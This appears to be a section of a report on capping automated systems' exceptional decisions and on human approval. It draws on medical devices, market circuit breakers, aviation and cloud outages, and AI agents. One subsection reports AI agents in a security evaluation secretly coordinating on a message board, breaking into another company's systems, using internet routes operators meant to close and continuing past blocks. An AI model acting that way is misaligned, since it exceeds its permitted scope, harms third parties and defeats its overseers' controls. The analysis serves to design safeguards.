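One of two competing responses to this evidence is to ask people less often and choose the questions better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely. Anthropic's data give this approach some support. The company reports that its users reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. People evidently do push back when a question concerns the whole task, although many of those rejections may be about design preferences rather than danger.

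The other response is to treat human approval as too weak to be a safeguard and leave the system stopped unless something stronger than a click releases it. In Yan's third group, "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, while "ask" rules sent 199 such actions to the same people, who approved 133. For access to private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without stopping any necessary one, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never".

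A firm refusal can block actions the user wants. In the same experiment, a "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested. Anthropic similarly argues that its agent should be allowed to continue after a block, because ending a long session over every false alarm would make the tool much less useful.

Claude Code allows both approaches. Users can set rules that always force a prompt, or choose a mode that refuses any action that would otherwise need one. Anthropic also documents "hard deny" rules, which block an action in auto mode even if the user has asked for it. Users can get round these rules by leaving auto mode, so Anthropic recommends putting deny rules in an organisation's central settings for actions that must never run. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes engineers at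 the vehicle company Nuro who forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns auto mode off for work on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with its study, which measured how testers respond to a stream of prompts rather than how well someone checks a single important change. The study therefore leaves open how often a reviewer who rarely sees a halt, and has time to examine it, catches a real problem, which is the number that matters most for a cap. Asking less often is a sound policy if the reviewer catches nine problems in ten, but if the rate is nearer one in six, a person's approval should not be enough to release an irreversible action.

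Until someone measures that, the stricter default is easier to defend where a mistake is permanent and waiting does little harm. When people can undo an action, approving it by mistake does less harm, and keeping the system stopped may do more harm than it prevents.

Operators can test their own reviewers using Anthropic's method of occasionally planting a harmful decision in the account, with no real action behind it. They would learn more from this than from an approval rate, which is one of the measures Ruan and Zhang's watchdog uses. The average Claude Code user, with an approval rate of 97 percent, would exceed the watchdog's 95 percent limit. But a high approval rate may mean either that the reviewer is careless or that the system is nearly always right. Planted cases can distinguish the two, as long as reviewers cannot recognise them and the operator also plants some harmless decisions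 that look alarming.

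## Trials and records of automatic limits in medicine and on stock exchanges

Medicine and finance have used automatic limits for years, so researchers can measure their drawbacks in trials and trading records. Some insulin pumps switch off automatic control after delivering too much or too little insulin for too long. Implanted defibrillators deliver only a set number of shocks in one episode, and stock exchanges halt all trading when prices fall too far. None of these is exactly a cap on exceptional decisions, and the differences limit what an operator can learn from each.

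### Why an insulin pump gives up control

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first pump approved in the United States to adjust a person's insulin automatically. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose (blood sugar) level, and in automatic mode the pump raises or lowers the background supply of insulin to match. The user still has to enter meals into the pump.

According to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, after 4 hours at its maximum rate or 2.5 hours at its minimum, the pump switches to a constant rate based on past deliveries and stops responding to the sensor. The user can restore automatic control by entering a blood glucose reading from a finger prick. If nobody resolves the problem within 90 minutes, the pump goes into manual mode.

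A long period at an insulin pump's maximum delivery rate suggests that something is wrong. The insulin may not be reaching the body, perhaps because a tube is blocked. Or the sensor may be reading too high, and more insulin could push the person's real glucose dangerously low. The pump's own data isn't enough to distinguish these problems, but a fingerstick measures glucose without relying on the sensor.

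This limit closely resembles a cap, but it counts hours instead of decisions. The constant rate is the safe state, and manual mode is the fallback. The reset partly resembles an explanation budget, because the user must supply new evidence and the pump checks it. If the meter reading differs from the sensor's by 35 percent or more, the pump prompts the user for another reading or a calibration, in which the user corrects the sensor against the meter. But nobody has to find out why the pump spent four hours at its maximum, and a user tired of alerts could type in the sensor's own figure.

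The pump also leaves automatic mode for reasons unrelated to this limit. According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, it does so after certain alarms, including those for high glucose and blocked insulin flow. It also falls back to the constant rate when sensor data stop arriving for more than five minutes. The number of exits therefore overstates how often the limit itself stopped the pump.

### How often the 670G stopped

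*Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children 7–13 Years* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) followed 105 children who used the pump at home for three months. The pump left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times a week per child. Most exits followed prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. Long spells at maximum delivery are not on that list, although they would often accompany prolonged high glucose.

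The children's pumps were in automatic mode about 81 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for adolescents and 88 percent for adults in an earlier trial. Forlenza and colleagues suggest that the children did better than the adolescents because their parents supervised them.

The children's glucose improved despite the interruptions. It was in the target range 65 percent of the time, up from 56 percent in the two weeks before automatic mode was available. Their average HbA1c, a blood measure of glucose over the previous two or three months, fell from 7.9 to 7.5 percent. No child had a severe episode of low glucose. But every child used the same pump with the same limits, so the study cannot show whether the limits prevented such episodes or only interrupted a pump that was working well.

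Use tends to be lower outside trials. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* covers 71 children who started on pumps of this kind. Six gave up automatic mode within six months and four more gave up the system later, a total of 14 percent. Average time in automatic mode fell from 78 percent at four weeks to 63 percent at six months. The children who stopped had no worse glucose control at the start than those who continued.

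The ten children may include some who stopped for reasons unrelated to the exits. However, in other studies cited by Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, users' reasons for giving up the 670G included frequent exits and calibration requests. This fits Ye's warning that people may bypass a safety function that trips too often, a risk that the availability formula leaves out.

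Practice may reduce the interruptions. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, a study of children and adolescents who received structured training, exits fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month. A two-week trial of a new cap might therefore overestimate how often the cap would stop the system later.

### What changed in the 780G

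Medtronic designed its next pump, the 780G, partly to reduce these exits. The current version allows much longer periods at the extremes and on the constant rate.

| Limit | 670G | Current 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Time at maximum delivery | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Time at minimum delivery | 2.5 hours | 3 to 6 hours, depending on the cause |
| Time at the constant rate before manual mode | 90 minutes | 4 hours |

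Carlson and colleagues tested the new system on 157 adolescents and adults for about three months. It left automatic mode 1.2 times a week and stayed in it 95 percent of the time. The most common causes of exits were users switching the mode off, missed calibrations and expired sensors. No participant had a severe episode of low glucose during this phase. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found 0.9 exits per person per week among 4,120 people in ordinary use, and the pump itself caused fewer than half of them.

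Automatic mode seems to have been available more of the time because it halted less often, not because resets were quicker. The children on the 670G spent about 33 hours a week outside automatic mode, or 5.6 hours per exit. The people in the 780G trial spent about 8.6 hours a week outside it, or roughly 7 hours per exit. These figures are rough because they include time when no sensor was in place.

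One of those two trials enrolled children and the other mostly adults, so a fairer comparison comes from FLAIR, a randomised trial described in *A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults*. Each of its 113 participants, aged 14 to 29, was to use both the 670G and its successor for 12 weeks, in random order. The table combines its main results with figures from Healio's *Next-generation artificial pancreas user-friendly option for teens with type 1 diabetes* (2020) and MDedge's *Automated insulin delivery system ‘getting better and better’* (2020).

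| Measure | Before the trial | 670G | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in automatic mode | – | 75% | 86% |
| Time in target range | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Daytime with high glucose | 42% | 37% | 34% |
| Time with very low glucose | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.46% |
| HbA1c | 7.9% | 7.6% | 7.4% |

The successor controlled high glucose better without causing more very low glucose. One participant had an episode of severely low glucose while using it, which the investigators judged unrelated to the treatment.

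However, FLAIR compared whole systems, and Medtronic had changed much more than the time limits. The successor automatically gives extra doses to correct high glucose, as often as every five minutes, and can give larger ones when it detects a meal. Its glucose target can also be lower than the 670G's normal fixed target of 120 milligrams per decilitre.

The successor's advantage over the 670G probably came mostly from better dosing rather than from more time in automatic mode. Participants on the 670G spent 75 percent of their time in automatic mode and gained 6 percentage points of time in range. If the gain is proportional to time in that mode, the successor's 86 percent would have produced a gain of about 7 points, but its actual gain was 10. The 7-point estimate could be too low if the 670G tended to drop out of automatic mode when glucose was hardest to control, which is when automatic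 dosing might have helped most.

Later users also had a sensor that needs no calibration, which removes one of the main causes of exits. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* reports about 0.1 exits a day with this sensor. The children's study of the 670G and the trial by Carlson and colleagues both used the older sensor, so the new one cannot explain the difference between them.

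No trial has changed only the time limits. The evidence shows that a pump with looser limits and better dosing can be safe, but an operator should not conclude that loosening a cap is safe without other improvements to the system.

### How many shocks a defibrillator may deliver

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a device in the chest that monitors the heart and can deliver an electric shock when the lower chambers beat dangerously fast. It acts within seconds without human approval. It stops delivering shocks after a set number in one episode, even if the fast rhythm continues.

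This is nearly a pure cap on exceptional decisions. Every shock is a high-risk action, and the device counts shocks and cannot exceed the limit. The main difference is that once the heart returns to a normal rhythm, the episode ends and the device regains its full allowance without anyone's approval.

A defibrillator that stops too early could leave a deadly heart rhythm untreated. *Subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* reports five years of results for a type that sits under the skin, outside the heart. The first shock ended the dangerous rhythm 90 percent of the time, and later shocks raised the total to 303 of 310 episodes (98 percent). A limit of one shock would therefore have left about 31 episodes unresolved instead of 7. Among those 7, the rhythm stopped in two patients after the fifth shock, when the recording had already finished, and further shocks succeeded in two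 others.

The same figures help explain why the device should not keep delivering shocks indefinitely. If each shock had a 90 percent chance of success regardless of earlier results, two shocks would end 99 percent of episodes and three would end 99.9 percent. The actual figure of 98 percent suggests that a shock is less likely to work after earlier ones have failed. The heart may be resistant to the treatment, or the device may be treating a rhythm that shocks cannot correct.

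Continuing to give shocks can also do harm. Implanted defibrillators sometimes give inappropriate shocks, meaning shocks for rhythms that are not life-threatening. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites an analysis in which more than 80 percent of these shocks were responses to fast rhythms from the upper chambers of the heart. Patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death. Shocks can weaken the heart muscle, set off new abnormal rhythms and cause clots. But patients with sicker hearts may also be more likely to receive shocks, so the shocks may not account for all the extra risk.

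A limit on each episode does not limit the total across episodes. *A Recalcitrant Electrical Storm and Implantable Defibrillator Exhaustion* (Kontogiannis, Georgiopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes a 60-year-old patient with an electrical storm, in which a dangerous heart rhythm returns at least three times within 24 hours and sets off the implanted defibrillator each time. The storm continued until the defibrillator's battery ran out.

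A daily limit would save the battery, but it might leave the patient unprotected during an electrical storm. The device has no safe state because a deadly heart rhythm needs treatment within minutes and the only fallback is an emergency team. A low cap is dangerous for such a machine unless the fallback is already close by.

### What the MADIT-RIT trial tested

MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial, tested whether it was safer for a defibrillator to wait before treating a fast heart rhythm. Doctors had believed that the device had to respond quickly, even to moderately fast rhythms, to prevent sudden death. As *Optimal Timing* describes, the trial assigned 1,500 patients to three groups. In one, the device treated only heart rates of at least 200 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds. In another, it waited 60 seconds before treating rates of 170 to 199 and 12 seconds before treating rates of 200 to 249.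 In the third, it had conventional settings, so it responded sooner or at lower rates.

The stricter triggers led to less inappropriate therapy. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, which summarises the randomised trials of such settings, reports that patients whose devices had higher rate thresholds also had a lower risk of death. They did not faint significantly more often, which had been the main worry about delaying therapy. A review, *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, recommends either of the trial's two stricter settings, or those used in another trial, ADVANCE III.

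Waiting helps partly because many fast rhythms end by themselves, and a device that acts within a second or two gives the heart little chance to recover on its own. Some other fast rhythms respond to pacing, a series of small electrical pulses much gentler than a shock.

MADIT-RIT varied which heart rhythms a device treats and how long they must last before treatment, but not how many shocks the device may give in an episode. Its results therefore cannot show whether a limit of five shocks is better than a limit of eight. They do support improving the detector before lowering the limit, because a false alarm harms the patient directly as well as using up part of the limit.

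Less rigorous evidence suggests the same conclusion. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only heart rates above 220 beats a minute. About 2 percent a year received inappropriate therapy, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the high threshold. The registry had no comparison group, so it cannot show how these patients would have done with ordinary settings.

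Implantable defibrillators with modern settings still give inappropriate shocks to about 7 percent of patients over four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. The paper proposes that patients could use a mobile application to confirm whether they need treatment. This would be a permission check on each shock, and it could work only while the patient was conscious enough to answer.

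### Halting a whole stock market

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when a stock index moves by a set percentage. It is much less like a cap on exceptional decisions than the pump or the defibrillator is, because it responds to the combined result of many people's and programs' decisions, whether or not any one of them was exceptional. Unlike the execution throttle, which stops one firm's software, it also stops traders who have done nothing unusual. Trading normally resumes after a set time, without anyone having to explain the move.

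Supporters argue that a trading halt gives brokers time to reach clients, get new instructions and collect money to cover losses. They also argue that it reminds traders that a market can absorb only so many sales at once. Critics reply that a halt traps people who need to sell and delays finding a fair price. *Critical Market Crashes*, which sets out both sides, notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers during the crash of 1987 and still had some of the largest losses. That comparison cannot settle whether halts help, because those countries differed from others in many ways besides their trading rules.

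At the start of January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5 percent, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7 percent. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule, after four days of trading. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility.

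Trading on US stock exchanges stopped for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 index fell 7 percent as investors reacted to the spread of Covid-19. The index did not reach the next threshold, 13 percent, on any of those days. In an MIT Sloan article, the economist Hui Chen questioned whether so many pauses were necessary when the market was responding to a real and major shock.

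The difference in spacing between thresholds may help explain why China's market hit its second threshold twice and the American market never did. After a halt at 5 percent, Chinese traders were only 2 points from the market closing for the day. After their first halt, American traders had another 6 points before the next pause. But the two markets also had different investors and were reacting to different news, so this explanation is at most plausible.

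### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Economists call the suspected problem the magnet effect. Suppose a fund plans to sell shares in the afternoon, and by noon the index is 1 point above the level that would halt trading until the next day. The fund may sell at once to avoid having to hold the shares overnight. Its sales push the index closer to that level, which gives other investors the same reason to sell early.

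*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, prices become much more volatile near the threshold, trading increases, and large falls become more likely than large rises. The circuit breaker therefore makes its own activation more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions. However, the overall effect on investors' welfare can be positive or negative.

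*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined Chinese shares that hit their individual price ceilings during the market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. This suggests that traders hurry when they fear losing access to the market. But the study covers only a small group of shares, and a share approaching its ceiling is rising, so the result does not directly show that people sold faster.

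By contrast, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that trading calmed down as shares approached their individual limits, and describes earlier findings on such limits as controversial. Both findings could be correct, because a limit on one share may cause less panic than a halt of the whole market. An investor who cannot sell that share can still raise money by selling others.

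A magnet effect is hard to separate from the effect of the bad news that caused the fall. When an index drops 6 percent in a day, people would sell quickly even if no halt were possible, and a day that reaches the threshold is by definition one on which selling continued. Researchers would ideally compare the same day with and without a circuit breaker, but this is possible only in a model. They also have few halts to study. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers just nine events across six countries in March 2020, one of the most turbulent months on record.

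A magnet effect is likely near some market-wide halts, but its size is uncertain, and China's experience is weak evidence about markets with more widely spaced thresholds. The effect may also depend on what triggers the halt. In the theoretical model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt at a fixed price level pulls the price towards that level, while a halt triggered by high volatility weakens the effect.

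The magnet effect does not apply directly to a single machine with its own cap, because the machine is not competing with others to act before the limit is reached. It may still behave differently as its allowance runs out, but for other reasons. A group of agents that share one allowance is a closer parallel. If each agent can see how much is left and gains from completing its own tasks, it has a reason to act before the others use up the rest. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulated purchasing agents could not show this effect, because they proposed purchases at fixed rates regardless of how much of the shared budget remained. An operator could weaken the incentive by reserving part of the allowance for each agent, so that none loses its share by waiting.

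## What accident investigations show

Investigators of a major accident often reconstruct second by second what an automated system did, so a reader can work out the count at which a cap would have stopped it. Their reports are much weaker evidence of how often caps work, because investigators study the flights that crash and the outages that reach the news, and rarely report on systems that halt in time and wait for their operators. If halts prevented 99 of every 100 accidents in an industry, the public record would contain only the hundredth, and halts would seem to fail every time.

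### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has a flight-control function called MCAS. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air becomes too steep, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In two crashes, a faulty sensor made that angle seem far too steep. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

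According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, the left sensor on the Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and on that flight it used the left one. AirInsight, a trade publication, counts 26 MCAS activations.

MCAS already paused after each activation and could not act again until the pilots used their trim switch, which moves the stabiliser electrically. A pilot who felt the nose drop would naturally use this switch to raise it, and five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS could push the nose back down. In effect, MCAS was limited to one activation, but each correction by the pilots allowed another. The Lion Air pilots could not have known this, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.

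Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees from wherever it was, so any movement the pilots did not reverse added to the next. The captain stayed in control by keeping the trim setting above 5 units, then handed over to the first officer at 5.4. The next activation lasted 8 seconds and lowered the setting to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Later activations lowered it further. Near the end, the pull on the control column reached 103 pounds, and the aircraft was still descending.

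Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development. KNKT reports that they judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would correct each one. But repetition increases the risk even with very reliable pilots. If a crew fully corrects 95 percent of activations, it has a 5 percent chance of failing to correct a single activation, but about a 74 percent chance of failing to correct at least one of 26. Boeing's simulator tests did not cover repeated activations, and the tests moved the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, the maximum at high speed.

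The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, approved a redesign of MCAS that allows one activation each time the sensed angle becomes too high. The trim switch no longer resets MCAS, which can activate again only after the sensed angle has returned to a low value. On a flight like Lion Air 610, where the bad reading persisted, MCAS would have activated once instead of 26 times. A cap of two or three would have been harder to defend, because two full activations could move the stabiliser 5 degrees if the pilots did not correct them.

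Another change might have prevented the crash without any cap. MCAS now ignores a sensor that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees, so a difference of 21 degrees would have kept it from activating. Boeing also stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser beyond a set position, which leaves pilots enough control to fly with the column alone. This limit works like a weighted cap because it restricts the accumulated effect, regardless of the number of activations.

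The cap on activations therefore matters most if both sensors fail in the same way. But if both readings swung repeatedly between high and low, each swing would reset the cap, and the position limit would have to prevent the buildup.

MCAS is also unusually easy to cap because the aircraft can fly without it. Boeing added it mainly to make the control column feel heavy enough in rare, steep manoeuvres. FAA tests confirmed that the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall, when the wings lose lift, met the rules with or without it.

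The cap also does not depend on why a sensor failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board disagreed with Ethiopia's investigators about why the sensor failed in the second crash, concluding that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane. Whatever the cause, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and a cap of one would have prevented the repetition as long as the reading stayed high.

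### The flight on the night before

The Lion Air aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous night with the same misaligned sensor, and MCAS activated repeatedly on that flight too. KNKT reports that the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. They then switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, and landed safely.

In this case, people successfully halted the system, but the aircraft went back into service without an adequate explanation. The captain reported disagreements between the airspeed and altitude readings but left out the stall warning, the use of the cutout switches and the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. The manager on duty treated the report as a routine defect. The airline's safety office received it outside working hours and did not process it until the next day. By then, the aircraft had taken off with a new crew, who did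 not mention the earlier problems in their recorded conversation before the flight.

An explanation budget would have kept MCAS off until someone had accepted an account of the first flight. But the captain's report might well have satisfied a hurried reviewer. A reviewer would also have needed to check the flight recorder, which contained better evidence, including the 21-degree difference between the sensors.

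A cap would not have fixed the other failures. A repair shop had misaligned the replacement sensor, and a proper test after installation should have revealed the error. The alert for disagreement between the sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which this one lacked. During the final flight, the crew faced several misleading warnings, an unfinished checklist and eight heading instructions from air traffic control. The FAA therefore required that safe flight after such a failure no longer depend on how quickly the pilots carried out an emergency procedure.

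### Knight Capital's missing counter

Knight Capital lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its software kept filling orders that it had already filled. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault began when a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting intended for the new code activated the old program instead.

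The old program originally had a suitable limit. It divided each customer's order into smaller orders, counted the shares it had bought or sold, and stopped when it had filled the original order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not check whether the old program still worked. When the program ran again seven years later, it no longer stopped when an order was filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the software sending them.

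The server produced over 4 million executions from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. The table estimates the effect a cap on excess executions would have had, assuming that executions arrived evenly and that losses rose in proportion to their number.

| Excess executions allowed | Time before the halt | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 seconds | $115,000 |
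| 10,000 | 7 seconds | $1.2 million |
| 100,000 | 68 seconds | $12 million |
| 1,000,000 | 11 minutes | $115 million |
| No cap | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The losses in the upper rows are probably too high, because small positions are cheaper to sell than large ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's orders made up over half of trading.

Almost any reasonable limit would have helped if the software had counted the right thing. The routing system normally handled about 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares, so a cap on all executions would have had to be very high. But a count of shares bought or sold beyond what the customer ordered should stay near zero on an ordinary day. The SEC cites a similar missing control, one that compares the orders leaving the system with those entering it.

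Knight also had a limit of $2 million on positions in the account that collected the unexplained shares, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight held positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, the account passed its limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limit and fell behind as trading increased. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a short discussion was expensive.

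Knight knew how to build such a stop. The SEC mentions in a footnote that one of the firm's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

The engineers' attempted repair also shows what can happen if people restore an allowance before they understand the fault. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. If Knight had capped excess executions at 10,000 per server, the faulty server would have halted within seconds. But if the engineers had then made the same repair and restarted everything, eight faulty servers could have produced another 80,000. Requiring the engineers to find the cause before restarting might have prevented this, though they could have met that requirement with a confident but wrong diagnosis.

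Other safeguards might have prevented the first round. A second technician could have noticed the missing code. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the old program, but nobody acted on them. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

The law already required Knight to have automatic limits. A rule on access to markets had applied to the firm for over a year, but Knight still lacked a working control. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. The execution throttle in European Regulation 2017/589 would address this kind of loop more directly, but only if a firm connected it to the software that sends the orders.

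### Amazon's health checks

In October 2025, automation at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, removed working equipment from service because it appeared broken. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes this as part of a wider outage in northern Virginia.

One outage affected a service that spreads internet traffic across many servers. A separate system regularly checks the servers' health and removes any that fail. During the outage, new servers joined before their network connections were ready, so some healthy equipment alternately failed and passed its checks. The extra work overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks. These delays triggered an automatic failover, which took capacity in whole data-centre zones out of service. Some customers' applications then had too little capacity to carry their traffic.

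Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. The automatic failover kept some healthy equipment out of service until engineers switched it off at 9:36. All the available healthy equipment could then return, which resolved the connection errors.

AWS said it would add a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover. It did not say what the limit would be or how the allowance would replenish. The name suggests a rate limit, which could still let automation remove all the capacity gradually.

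The right limit depends on how much spare capacity is left. Suppose an application receives 180 requests a second and uses three zones that can each serve 100. If the automation removes one zone, the other two can still serve all the traffic, but removing a second would leave capacity for only 100 requests a second, so the limit should be one zone. If traffic rose to 210 requests a second, removing even one zone would leave too little capacity.

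Such a limit reduces the number of requests served when the failures are real. If two of the three zones have failed and the automation may remove only one, half of the 180 requests a second will go to the other failed zone. The application will serve 90 requests a second, 10 fewer than the last zone could handle alone. But if the health checks are wrong, the limit lets the application serve all 180, at least 80 more than it would with only one zone left.

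A cap on removals would not have prevented the wider AWS outage, which began with a single bad deletion. AWS uses automated programs to keep the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database service up to date. One program checked that its set of addresses was newer than the one in use, but it was delayed, and by the time it acted, the check was out of date and it overwrote a new set with an old one. Another program then deleted the old set, and the database service lost all the addresses for its main entry point in the region. Only a cap of zero would have stopped that deletion. A rule against deleting any set still in use would have been simpler and would still have allowed routine clean-up.

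After the outage, the company disabled the address-updating automation worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protections before turning it back on. An explanation budget requires a similar procedure, but here engineers chose it after the damage, and no counter triggered it.

### OpenAI's agents and the impossible tasks

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a security evaluation had set up an unapproved message board and that some had broken into another company's systems. According to Bouke, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. OpenAI attributed the behavior to impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long tasks, and messages between agents.

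No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If agents discussed 100 tasks, for example, they discussed 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks (47 percent) and 7 of the other 700 (1 percent). Dividing 47 percent by 1 percent gives Bouke's ratio of about 47 for out-of-scope coordination. The ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks the agents discussed, as long as the 22 and 93 percent figures refer to the same 898 tasks.

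The ratio is per task rather than per attempt, and agents probably tried for longer on tasks they could not solve, which gave them more chances to look for help on the board. If they made twenty times as many attempts on those tasks, the ratio per attempt would be only about 2.3. Some of the 198 tasks may also have been very hard but possible. The ratio is good evidence that the coordination was concentrated on tasks where agents were stuck, but it does not show how much more likely a stuck agent is to break a rule at its next attempt.

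OpenAI's figures are consistent with persistence playing a role in agents' use of the board. Almost no agents used it at the three lowest of seven settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before acting, and about 7 percent did at the highest. But more effort may also make a model better at finding a way around a barrier, so persistence may not explain the whole increase.

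A cap on attempts might have stopped many of these agents before they looked for outside help. Nobody can work out the right cap from the public record, because OpenAI did not report how many attempts came before the first message or how many out-of-scope actions the environment blocked. The cap would also have had to allow enough attempts for the agents to solve the other 700 tasks.

A cap on out-of-scope actions would not require that estimate, but it would have to cover all the agents together. A limit of one per agent would still have allowed 1,200 of them. A shared limit of five would have stopped the evaluation at the fifth, and waiting would have done little harm because no customer depended on the work. A reviewer examining those five might also have noticed that the agents were stuck on tasks no model had solved.

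A limit on exceptional actions depends on a detector that recognises them in time. In a case involving an OpenAI agent and an Australian government website, the developer did not detect an event of 18 June until 11 August, 54 days later.

The environment made these failures much easier. Bouke examined 22 incidents from several developers and found that in 19, agents had a route to the internet that the operators had meant to close or restrict. In all seven incidents involving several agents, the agents used an improvised shared channel. Closing those routes would probably have helped more than lowering a limit on attempts, although a limit could still have helped when an agent found a route that the operator had missed.

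Agents continued instead of stopping in 13 of the 22 incidents, and the reports on five others did not mention stopping. The share that continued is likely to be higher in this sample than in ordinary use. Twenty of the incidents had an effect outside the permitted scope, and a report written after such an effect usually describes the attempt that succeeded. In one incident, Google's Gemini broke into three systems but stopped each time it recognised that the target was real. If it had recognised this before breaking in, there would probably have been no incident to report.

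### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and stopped cars added to the congestion.

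A short queue can grow quickly in these conditions. Suppose 20 remote staff can each answer one request a minute, and 60 requests arrive every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 20 minutes for an answer. Although each car has stopped as a precaution, together they block the streets that ambulances and repair crews need.

Asking for confirmation is a permission check, but it works like a cap of zero whenever a car decides to ask. A higher limit might have reduced the backlog by letting each car cross several dark junctions before asking, but a low limit would only have delayed the problem. If 700 cars had shared the 7,000 crossings equally, each would have made ten. A limit of five would have forced all 700 to stop and ask, many at about the same time. None would have reached a limit of 20, but that limit would also have done nothing to detect cars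 that were crossing dangerously.

The requests had a common cause, so a member of staff could have dealt with many of them at once by confirming that the power was out in a district and restoring the allowance for every car there, subject to a new limit. One mistaken confirmation would affect many cars, so the member of staff should check the report against another source, such as the electricity company. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

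The power cut and the limited number of remote staff also contributed. Where a car waits matters too. A cap designed so that the car can reach a safe state would require it to request approval before entering a narrow street it might block.

### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise said its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was.

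No cap on exceptional decisions would have prevented the dragging if the car still stopped by pulling over. Even with a limit of one, the collision would have triggered a halt, and the car would have begun the same pull-over. The car needed a different response after the collision, or a reliable check that nobody was underneath it before it moved again.

Remote staff would have had almost no time to intervene. The car reached about 11 kilometres an hour, a speed at which it travels 6 metres in two seconds. A person could have helped only if the car had stayed still until it received permission to move. Cruise changed its software to keep its cars stationary after a crash like this one.

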